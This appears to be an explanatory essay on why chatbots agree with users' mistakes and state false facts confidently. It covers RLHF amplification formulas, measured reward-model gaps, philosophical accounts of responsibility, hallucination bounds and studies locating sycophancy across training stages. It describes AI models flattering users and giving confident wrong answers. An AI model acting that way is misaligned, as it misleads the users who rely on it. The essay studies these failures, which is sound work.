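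*The Polite Liar* claims that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one. This claim is about the conflict test, so matched tests can't establish it. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that raters don't care about accuracy, because they may not know which answer is right. Ben, for example, would pick Sydney if he didn't know the capital of Australia.

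### How rewards change a model's answers

Both tests involve choices between two answers. How much these choices change a model depends on what the model already writes and how hard the developer trains it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief, but its main theorem holds for any measurable property of an answer, including being confident and wrong.

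Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this stage of training, and let $r(x,y)$ be the answer's score. The optimisation strength, $\beta$, is large when the developer's penalty for drifting from the starting model is small. The model that best balances high scores against that penalty gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

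Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, which is larger for answers with higher scores. Dividing by $Z$, the average weight under the starting model, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now let $g$ be 1 for answers that have some property and 0 for those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of answers with the property changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}_{\beta}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

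Here $p$ is the share before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without the property. Training makes a property more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, those with the property get a larger average weight than those without it.

For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says he thinks it does, which is false. Suppose the model agrees with him 40% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correcting answer scores 0.5, and the optimisation strength is 2. Agreeing answers then have a weight of $e^{2}$, about 7.39, and correcting answers have a weight of $e^{1}$, about 2.72. The average weight is $0.4 \times 7.39 + 0.6 \times 2.72$, about 4.59. So agreement rises by $0.4 \times 0.6 \times (7.39 - 2.72) / 4.59$, about 24 percentage points, to 64%.

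If the model had agreed 1% of the time, the same reward and strength would have raised agreement to only about 2.7%. The table shows results for other strengths.

| Agreement before training | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 99% |

The theorem predicts which properties will spread, but not which of them caused the reward. If agreeing answers happened to be longer and the reward responded only to length, agreement would still spread, just as green balls reach the bottom of the toy. Finding out what the reward selects for still requires changing one property at a time.

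### Why the shares do not add up

It may not make sense to ask how much of the 64% is due to the text the model learned from and how much to the reward, though some questions of this kind have good answers. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) points out that in classical physics it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the gravitational force and another the electrical force, so a physicist can calculate each separately.

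In the example, the causes don't separate this way. The model initially agrees 1% of the time, and the reward scores both kinds of answer equally. Changing only the earlier training, so that the model starts at 40%, adds 39 percentage points. Changing only the reward, at strength 2, adds 1.7 points. Changing both adds about 63 points, which is 23 more than the two separate effects combined, and those 23 points depend on both causes.

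Statisticians can still produce shares by adopting a rule for the part that needs both causes. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026), whose example is a cancer patient exposed to both smoking and asbestos, divides that part equally. In the worked example, that rule would assign about 78% of the agreement to the earlier training, 20% to the reward and 2% to the background rate. But the equal split is a convention, and a different one would give different shares.

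The contributions do add up if we measure agreement by the logarithm of its odds instead of by percentages. On that scale, training adds the strength times the score gap, here $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, wherever the model starts. This doesn't help much with dividing responsibility, because users are affected by how often the model agrees with their mistakes, which is a percentage. The strength and the score gap also still multiply each other, so we can't say how much of that 1 came from the people who set the strength and how much from the people whose choices produced the gap.

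### From raters' choices to the reward

A score gap of 0.5 may sound arbitrary, but it corresponds to a definite preference among raters, because the usual formula for reward models makes the gap equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Shapira and colleagues take all pairs of an agreeing answer, $y_1$, and a correcting answer, $y_0$, and define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average

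$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' preferences fit the method's assumptions and there is enough data, $B(x)$ equals the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers. A gap of 0.5 appears when raters prefer the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. So a fairly mild preference among raters is enough to take the model from 40% agreement to 64%.

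Even when raters prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons, the reward model can still score correcting answers higher on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B(x)$ is about −0.09, so correction gets the higher average score, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. This is a reason to be careful with studies of raters that report only how often one kind of answer wins.

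Shapira and colleagues also show that when a reward model can't match the raters' preferences exactly, the raters' bias still produces a gap in the same direction if the bias is large enough to outweigh the model's errors. They suggest that raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake, and conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts.

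### Measured reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, which other researchers had trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128 answers.

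The reward models usually scored the correcting answers higher, but on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many weights as the smallest.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N, which involves no training. A model writes N answers to a prompt, and the program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This fits the theory well, and the test is fair because the answers came from a different model from the one used to measure the gap. The researchers also compared that model with a version trained with reinforcement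 learning, which was more sycophantic.

The 30% to 40% figure is less secure. As Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, the two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. The instruction to agree told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, so the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging or assertive, and the reward models may have responded to that tone. Some prompts also had no factual mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

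The experiment is close to a conflict test, but it sets agreement, rather than confidence, against accuracy. In the researchers' example about muscle and fat, the agreeing answer begins "Yes, you're basically right" and the correcting one begins "Actually, the correct answer is No". If the reward model scores the first higher, that is evidence of selection for agreement over accuracy. Because neither answer is hedged, the comparison doesn't show how the reward model would score a correct answer that sounded unsure.

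### Whether optimisation only amplifies

Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", and conclude that the biases must come from the learned reward. In one sense, this follows from their formula. If agreeing and correcting answers all had the same score, no amount of optimisation would change how often the model agreed.

The engineers who choose the strength have a part in the result, because their choice can greatly affect how much harm the model does. With the same raters, the same reward and the same starting rate of 1%, a strength of 2 gives a model that agrees with the false belief 2.7% of the time, and a strength of 10 gives one that agrees 60% of the time.

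The strength of optimisation can even determine whether agreement rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers with very high scores can dominate when optimisation is strong. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten correcting answers score 0, and the other one in ten are excellent and score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, and agreement rises from 40% to about 45% at a strength of 0.5. But at a strength of 2 it falls to about 11%, because the few excellent corrections get enormous weights. If the scores of agreeing and correcting answers were swapped, weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy and strong optimisation would produce it.

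Optimisation can also make a model more one-sided than its raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. With no penalty for drifting from its starting version, the model that maximises the reward gives the majority's answer every time. With the usual penalty, the model also inherits the starting version's leanings, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues designed a different penalty that aims to reproduce the raters' split. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch between model and reward model by 29% and 41%, so the mismatch results partly from a choice of method.

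The formula also implies that training cannot produce an answer that the starting model would never give. Real training is less predictable when an answer is merely rare, because the model learns only from the answers it happens to sample. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using very small models that played a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed a few times the player should try a hammer. When the game records used for pretraining showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs in the 1-in-232 case did. The explanation does not depend on the rewarded action being sensible, as it is in this game, so a larger budget could presumably also let a model discover that a rare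 kind of bluff earns reward.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when it is applied. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that it mostly sharpens what a model already does if it comes after training on example solutions. When applied directly to a partly pretrained model, reinforcement learning also increased the share of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts, which suggests it was adding to what the model could do.

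The toy sieve sorts balls without changing them. Sober held a similar view of natural selection, which Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, summarises as the claim that selection can't explain why an individual organism has the traits it does. Reinforcement learning differs from the sieve because it changes the weights that generate every later answer. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from other obstacles. Shapira and colleagues' formula leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately, and it assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. The formula is a good guide to the direction of change, but one shouldn't expect its percentages to hold for a commercial chatbot.

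Engineers who worry about amplification can reduce the strength, but they can also measure the reward gap before training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.5 points, equal to the gap between the scores. The researchers haven't tested this correction in training, and it requires a program that reliably detects agreement. Even if it worked perfectly, the model would still agree with the user about muscle and fat 40% of the time, because the penalty cancels only what this stage of training would have added.

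## When a contributor is responsible

"Responsible" can mean that someone caused a result, is to blame for it, or owes compensation for it. It helps to separate these meanings before asking who is responsible, because one can apply without the others. An engineer who makes optimisation too strong can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a model that agrees with most of its users' mistakes. She has then helped cause those answers, but she isn't necessarily to blame for them or obliged to compensate anyone who relied on them.

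### Senses of the word

*Hart on Responsibility* discusses a story about a drunken sea captain that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to illustrate the different meanings of "responsible". The captain's job made him responsible for everyone on board. He was drunk throughout his last voyage, and so was responsible for losing the ship. Some people thought he was insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He said the winter storms were responsible, but the courts held him responsible. Hart grouped these uses into four kinds: role, cause, liability and mental capacity. Storms can be responsible only as causes, since it makes no sense to blame them or hold them legally liable.

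Later writers divide liability further. In *Varieties of responsibility* (2018), the philosophers of technology van de Poel and Sand distinguish blameworthiness, accountability, liability, obligation and virtue. Accountability here means owing others an explanation, and a person can owe one without deserving blame. The table shows how the six senses that matter most for chatbots apply to Hart's captain and to an invented dissertation title.

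| Sense | The captain | The invented title |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | His drinking led to the wreck | Raters' choices made such titles more likely |
| Role | His job was to keep everyone safe | A manager's job was to check the model before release |
| Blameworthiness | He deserves criticism for drinking on duty | An engineer deserves criticism if she knew of the fault and ignored it |
| Answerability | He has to explain what happened | The developer owes users an explanation |
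| Legal liability | A court can make him pay | A court might make a company pay |
| Duty to repair | He owes the victims' families help | Someone has to retrain the model or warn its users |

Blameworthiness and answerability are backward-looking responsibility, which concerns what has already happened. A duty to repair or prevent something is forward-looking responsibility. A person can have one without the other. For example, a new head of safety isn't to blame for a fault her predecessor left behind, but she is now responsible for fixing it.

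People who blame different parties for the same chatbot error, such as a false title, often mean different things by "responsible", so they could all be right. When OpenAI points to tests that reward guessing, it is making a claim about causes, which could be true even if OpenAI owed every misled user an apology. A lawyer who says the deployer is responsible may mean only that the deployer is the one to sue. Someone who says users should check what they cite is talking about a duty to prevent harm.

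Legal liability is especially easy to separate from blame. In *Culpability and Compensation*, Steel considers it almost undeniable that English private law can require someone who is not morally at fault to pay compensation. So a judgment against a company wouldn't prove that anyone there behaved badly. The company may also have behaved badly even if it owes nothing in law.

### The conditions for blame

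Accounts of blame usually require that a person contributed to the outcome, did something wrong, knew or should have known what might happen, had enough control to act otherwise, and is the kind of being that can answer for its actions. The excuses of ignorance and compulsion go back to Aristotle. Each condition has cases that are hard to decide.

A person can be answerable for a result even if, on a strict reading, she didn't contribute to it. Suppose a manager skips a required check for false biographies before a model's release, and it later turns out that the check would have missed the fault. Skipping it made no difference, so strictly she didn't contribute to the false biographies. But it was her job to see that they didn't reach users, who can fairly ask why she didn't try. She is to blame for skipping the check and answerable for the result, though it would be a stretch to blame her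 for the biographies themselves.

A person can also be connected to a harm without having done anything wrong. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Two friends have a picnic, and while one gets the drinks from the car, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. Kutz thinks the friend who got the drinks owes the gardener some response, such as an apology, because the picnic was hers too. An engineer who did her own work well may similarly owe users an explanation for a fault a colleague introduced.

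Ignorance excuses some contributors but not others. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. If he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, perhaps he isn't to blame, but a court may ask what he should have known. Similarly, an engineer might not know that her reward model favours confident errors, but only because she has never measured it, which would take an afternoon.

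It isn't obvious why the engineer's failure to look should count against her if she never consciously decided to take a risk. Hart argued that people are responsible for negligence when they were capable of taking more care. Greenberg, in *'But What Does that Say About Me?'*, objects that this doesn't adequately explain why negligence speaks badly of the person. One possible explanation is that users depend on the engineer to look because they can't look themselves, which would make her ignorance worse than theirs.

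Control is also a matter of degree. Van de Poel and Sand note the common assumption that nobody can be responsible for what is beyond her control, but add that different kinds of responsibility may require different kinds of control. Suppose a rater earns a fixed sum for each comparison, which should take three minutes, and finding the right dissertation title would take ten. She can look it up, but she would lose the pay for at least two other comparisons, which may be too much to ask for a dissertation title. If the answers disagreed about a safe dose of a drug, however, she should check or refuse to choose.

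The last condition, being able to answer for one's actions, excludes someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. It is harder to apply to an AI judge that prefers a false title and writes plausible reasons for its choice. A company raises a different difficulty because it is unclear whether it is an agent distinct from its staff.

### Whether the model itself can be responsible

The usual view is that a language model cannot be morally responsible for what it writes. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires the ability to make commitments. Someone who promises to return a book understands the promise as her own and can recognise later if she has broken it. On Keshet's account, making a commitment requires thoughts that have meaning for the thinker and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.

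Keshet thinks a person who sees a dog where there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22 °C when the temperature is 10 °C is only malfunctioning, because the number has meaning only for the people who made the thermometer and read it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's words. A model may give different answers to the same question, but it doesn't choose between them, because a program draws the words at random from the model's probabilities.

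Functionalists could object that a sufficiently complex model might have real beliefs, since they hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that playing the role doesn't make a state meaningful to the model. This won't persuade functionalists, who think the role is enough. Keshet also says that models don't sample their own answers during training. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model wrote. Being rewarded for an answer falls well short of being committed to it, but the case against the model can't rest only on how pretraining works.

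Some researchers attribute agency or moral responsibility to language models, and Keshet cites Zafar (2025) and Boland (2025) as examples. Liang and colleagues also treat the model as an agent in their account of machine bullshit, though that is a weaker claim than holding it responsible. But even if a model could be to blame for a false title, the people who rewarded it for such titles wouldn't be excused, just as a manager who pays a salesman for lying isn't excused because the salesman is also to blame.

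### Contributions too small to notice

A rater might accept all this and still say that her choice was one of hundreds of thousands, so the model would have been just as bad without it. This is part of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed to an outcome. Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the version Nefsky uses, a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch, which increases the current through a victim by too little for him to notice. By the last notch he is in agony, yet each torturer can say that the pain would have been just as bad without her turn.

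Parfit suggested that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should belong to that set. Kutz would say that an act belongs if the person intends it as their part in a joint project. This fits the torturers well but raters less well, because raters join a project to improve a chatbot and may not know what the company does with their choices.

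Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that such acts make no difference. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he sells 25. If he sells 67 in a day, any one customer could have stayed away without changing the order. If he sells exactly 75, any one of them could have prevented the suffering of 25 chickens by not buying. A customer who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in the second situation, so the expected number of chickens that suffer because of her purchase is $\frac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1$. Kagan concludes that she shouldn't buy the chicken if one chicken's suffering outweighs her pleasure in eating it.

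Kagan argues that at least one of the torturers' notches must make a difference the victim can feel, although their case seems different because each notch seems too small. Suppose someone asks the victim after every notch whether he is in pain. He says "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so his answer must change at some notch, and that notch made a difference he could feel. Each torturer therefore risks being the one who causes a noticeable increase in pain.

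Nefsky rejects this step. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, summarises her objection that any thresholds in such cases are vague, so no single tiny addition ever crosses one. Kagan's argument resembles the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains one at a time clearly does. Nefsky argues that philosophers still have to confront this paradox, so Kagan can't simply use it to prove that there is a sharp threshold.

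Both may be partly wrong. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, but not necessarily one that anyone can perceive. This is a problem for Kagan, who thinks that only differences the victim can feel matter in a case like the torturers'.

### One label among hundreds of thousands

Kagan's argument fits a preference label, the record of one rater's choice, better than it fits a notch on the dial. A reward model's scores are definite numbers, and a user either receives a false title or doesn't, so a label can slightly change the probability of a false answer without producing an imperceptible amount of falsehood. A popular chatbot gives so many answers that a slight change may affect some of them.

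Suppose 300,000 labels together raise the rate of confident false answers by three percentage points, and users ask the model 100 million questions. The labels then cause three million more confident false answers. If each label has about the same effect, changing one label would prevent about ten of those answers. These numbers are invented, and equal effects are a large assumption, since later labels may add little if the reward model has already learned the pattern from earlier ones.

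The figure of ten should reflect what would change if one rater had chosen differently, and dividing the harm among the raters gives only a rough guide to that. In Kagan's example, five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Dividing the total credits each person with five lives, but the fifth could have left to save somebody else and all 25 would still have been saved.

Changing a label might also alter other answers unpredictably, because it would slightly change the course of training. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky considers a similar claim that the small atmospheric disturbance from driving could cause a storm somewhere. She replies that it is just as likely to prevent one, so these effects cancel out. For the same reason, a rater should ignore the accidental effects of her label and consider only its tendency to favour confident errors.

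Venkatesh raises a different problem, which he calls pre-emption. In an example from Bernard Williams, George can take a job developing chemical weapons, and another scientist will do the same work if he refuses. His research would have a large effect, but his taking the job makes no difference. A rater considering resigning may be in George's position if the company would give her comparisons to someone who chooses just as she does. But this doesn't excuse careless rating, because if she stays and picks the accurate answer, nobody will pick the confident one in her place.

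Even where the expected harm is real, it may be a poor guide to blame. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun on most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's drives can have the same expected harm and benefit as one of Lavish's, so a rule based on expected harm has to condemn both drives or neither. Similarly, one rushed label from a usually careful rater may do as much harm as one label from a colleague who never reads the answers. It seems wrong to judge the two raters alike, so we need to look at how each works over time.

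Nefsky proposes that an act can help bring about an outcome without making the difference. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that appeals to joining in or showing solidarity need an account of this kind. Someone who asks why she should pour her pint of water into a cart for thirsty men wants to know how it could help them. A rater who asks why she should check a title likewise deserves to know how checking could help, and part of the answer is that her label has a small but definite effect on the scores.

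### A measure of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern offer a way to put a number on a person's part in a collective result. Their degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make this person's contribution decisive. It is 0 for anyone whose contribution isn't a cause at all. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before one voter can change the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, each of the six could have changed the result alone, and each has a degree of 1.

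Now suppose five raters compare a false title with "I don't know", and the company records the majority's choice as the label.

| Votes for the false title | Other votes that would have to change | Degree for each rater who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 1 |

These degrees add up to 3 when the vote is close and to about 1.67 when it is unanimous, so they aren't shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that a degree of responsibility doesn't behave like a probability, even though it also lies between 0 and 1.

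The same formula gives each label in a large dataset a tiny degree of responsibility. Suppose a very simple reward model favours whichever kind of answer wins most of 300,000 comparisons, and confident answers win 186,000 of them, or 62%. Another 35,999 labels would have to change before any single label could decide the result, so each label for the confident answer has a degree of responsibility of 1/36,000. A real reward model doesn't just count votes, so this example shows only how quickly the measure shrinks.

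*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. It is therefore a reasonable description of the part of our thinking that treats a unanimous vote differently from a close one. Chockler and Halpern say that the measure leaves out intentions and alternative actions, and they don't present it as a complete account of moral responsibility.

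It also leaves out what a person knows, so they define a separate degree of blame. This is her average degree of responsibility across the situations she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

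A rater's degree of blame depends most on how likely she thinks it is that the title is false. Suppose she picks the title and thinks each of the other four raters is equally likely to pick either answer. If she knows the title is false, her degree of blame for its winning is about 0.52. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is false, her degree of blame falls to about 0.05. But being gullible could also lower it, so we have to ask what she ought to have believed, as with the doctor.

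Differences in power and pay are harder to account for. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* allows for voters with different numbers of votes, but having more votes is different from being able to change the rules. When the vote is 3 to 2, each rater in the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1. The manager who told the raters to prefer a definite answer also has a degree of 1 if her instruction decided the result. Yet she could have changed thousands of labels by rewriting one sentence, while each rater could have changed only their own. The formula also gives the same result whether a rater would lose an hour's wages by checking an answer or is on a salary and would lose nothing.

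### Questions for each contributor

Three questions bring these considerations together for any party to a chatbot's answers:

- Did it select for confidence over accuracy?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that it was doing so?
- Could it have done otherwise at reasonable cost?

An agent is a good candidate for blame if the answer to all three questions is yes. If the answer to the second or third is no, the party may have an excuse, but it can still owe users an explanation or have a duty to fix the model.

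Ben is a mixed case. He picks the answer that sounds more confident because he has no time to look anything up. When that answer is wrong, he selects for confidence over accuracy. He doesn't know it is wrong, but he knows he hasn't checked it. Whether he had a reasonable alternative may depend on whether his screen has a "can't tell" button, which was someone else's decision.

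## What the training text contributes

Some of a chatbot's errors come from false statements in its training text, but OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination proves that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the text were true. A developer therefore can't fully answer complaints about invented dissertation titles by blaming the things people make up on the internet.

### Errors from error-free text

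The proof depends on the idea that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Suppose someone mixes real sentences with an equal number of random errors, such as wrong birthdays, and wants to sort them. A language model can do this, because it gives every sentence a probability, and one can call a sentence valid if its probability is above a threshold. A model that rarely wrote errors would give them low probabilities, so it would sort well. If nothing can sort the sentences well, then, the model must write errors. In its simplest form, the result is

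$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and wrong sentences. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model writes the sentences above the threshold with how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model that gave those sentences too much or too little total probability could predict the text better by correcting that total.

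When people's birthdays appear nowhere in the text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the model sorts about half the mixture wrongly, no better than a coin toss. The bound is then close to $1 - \delta$, and a model with a small $\delta$ gets nearly all of these birthdays wrong. Always answering "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but $\delta$ would then be large because the model would write "I don't know" far more often than people do.

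Training text includes some people's birthdays and omits others. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many are missing with a method devised by Alan Turing. In this method, the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people the text left out, so one should expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

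A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in the training text and which models rarely get wrong. It also shows that adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. People who write "I don't know" are describing gaps in their own knowledge, and the model has different gaps.

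The theory simplifies what a fact is. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the theory grew out of a framework that has no semantic notion of truth and counts as a fact whatever the source of the training text might state. That framework also assumes that all statements missing from the text are equally likely to be true. This is nearly right for birthdays but not for dissertation titles, since a model trained on Kalai's papers could rule out medieval poetry as the subject, even though it couldn't work out the exact title.

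Das and Srivastava also prove, under similar assumptions, that a model that produces statements outside its training text will very probably produce some false ones, however well or badly calibrated it is. They show that more training text is not enough to avoid errors either.

Miao and Kearns tested the theory on very simple language models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half of what the rule of thumb suggests, but it fits the bound because miscalibration rose too. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, halved hallucination in some cases. So whoever decides how often each document appears in the training text has some influence on the error rate, even if every document is accurate.

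### Where the confident tone comes from

The bound applies to false statements, whatever their tone. A well-calibrated pretrained model that has not learned Kalai's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so its probabilities reflect the uncertainty. But the user sees only the one date that the program samples, written the way people usually write dates.

People usually write biographical facts, such as birthdays, without hedging. An obituary gives a date of birth because the family knew it, and someone who doesn't know when a stranger was born rarely publishes a page about it, so writers who sound confident about such facts generally know them. A model trained on this writing can produce the same confident tone about people who never appeared in it.

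Example answers may make this worse. OpenAI's paper cites Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Training after pretraining multiplied the preferred answer's lead over the runner-up by about two to twenty, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few percentage points. In the OLMo-2 models, the lead grew at every stage, starting with the example answers. The models became surer without becoming much more accurate, although the study measured this through probabilities, not wording.

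Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence to particular training examples. They asked models questions, then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. For each answer, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared only the language of confidence. They estimated an example's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in the same direction as training on the stated confidence.

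For the OLMo2 model with 13 billion weights, examples about the subject won only 0.78 comparisons for each one they lost, while for the 7-billion version they won 1.42. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. This is plausible for the larger model, but they didn't retrain it without the examples, so their method is better evidence of similarity than of cause.

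### Sycophancy before preference training

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether sycophancy also starts before any rater is involved. That year, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies of invented users. One was Alice, a language researcher who thought her field was making remarkable progress. The models had to say whether they agreed that most recent research in the field was on the wrong track. Large models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's view, even without preference training. Perez and colleagues thought the models might have learned this from discussion websites, where people with similar views talk to each other.

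The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist was startled by the result, because it isn't obvious why a pretrained model would predict that an assistant will agree with whoever is asking. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models. The model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, barely more than chance, and an OpenAI employee got 56.7% for the pretrained GPT-4. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. Readers suggested that a difference in the statistic or prompt might explain the conflict with Anthropic's result, but nostalgebraist tried changing both and the results changed little.

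*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports nostalgebraist. The researchers added misleading cues to questions, such as a user's wrong suggestion, and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times and its chat version about 5,950 times. Three other pretrained models also switched very rarely compared with their chat versions. The pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B was the exception and switched 5,580 times. This may be because Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, though Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this.

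These are counts, not rates, so a pretrained model that got few questions right in this format would have had few right answers to abandon. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) raises a related concern, that comparing models in a chat format can make a mechanism formed in pretraining appear to come from later training.

Yao and colleagues explain much of the dispute by separating two behaviours. When a question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every pretrained model moved towards B, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. But much of this shift came just from seeing the letter, since a sentence that only mentioned B as an option had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

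The results were different when the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models that could be tested this way mostly kept their right answers. Every version with later training abandoned right answers more often than its pretrained original. Among the Tülu-3 models, the version trained only on example answers did so most often, and preference training then reduced the rate.

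Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages and found that most gave way to users before post-training. Their test used moral questions, and they wrote the model's first verdict themselves, which the model might not have given on its own. Still, in two models the effect grew when the training data changed. In OLMo-3 7B, a user's disagreement at first raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 24 percentage points, and by 59 after 2,000 more training steps. During those steps, the developers had started mixing instruction-style data into the later part of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed small until the model was trained on example answers.

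A "pretrained" model may therefore have learned from much more than ordinary writing, which could explain some of the conflicting results. Huang and Cai also found that pretraining is a poor predictor of which questions a released model will give way on. That pattern forms mostly in later training.

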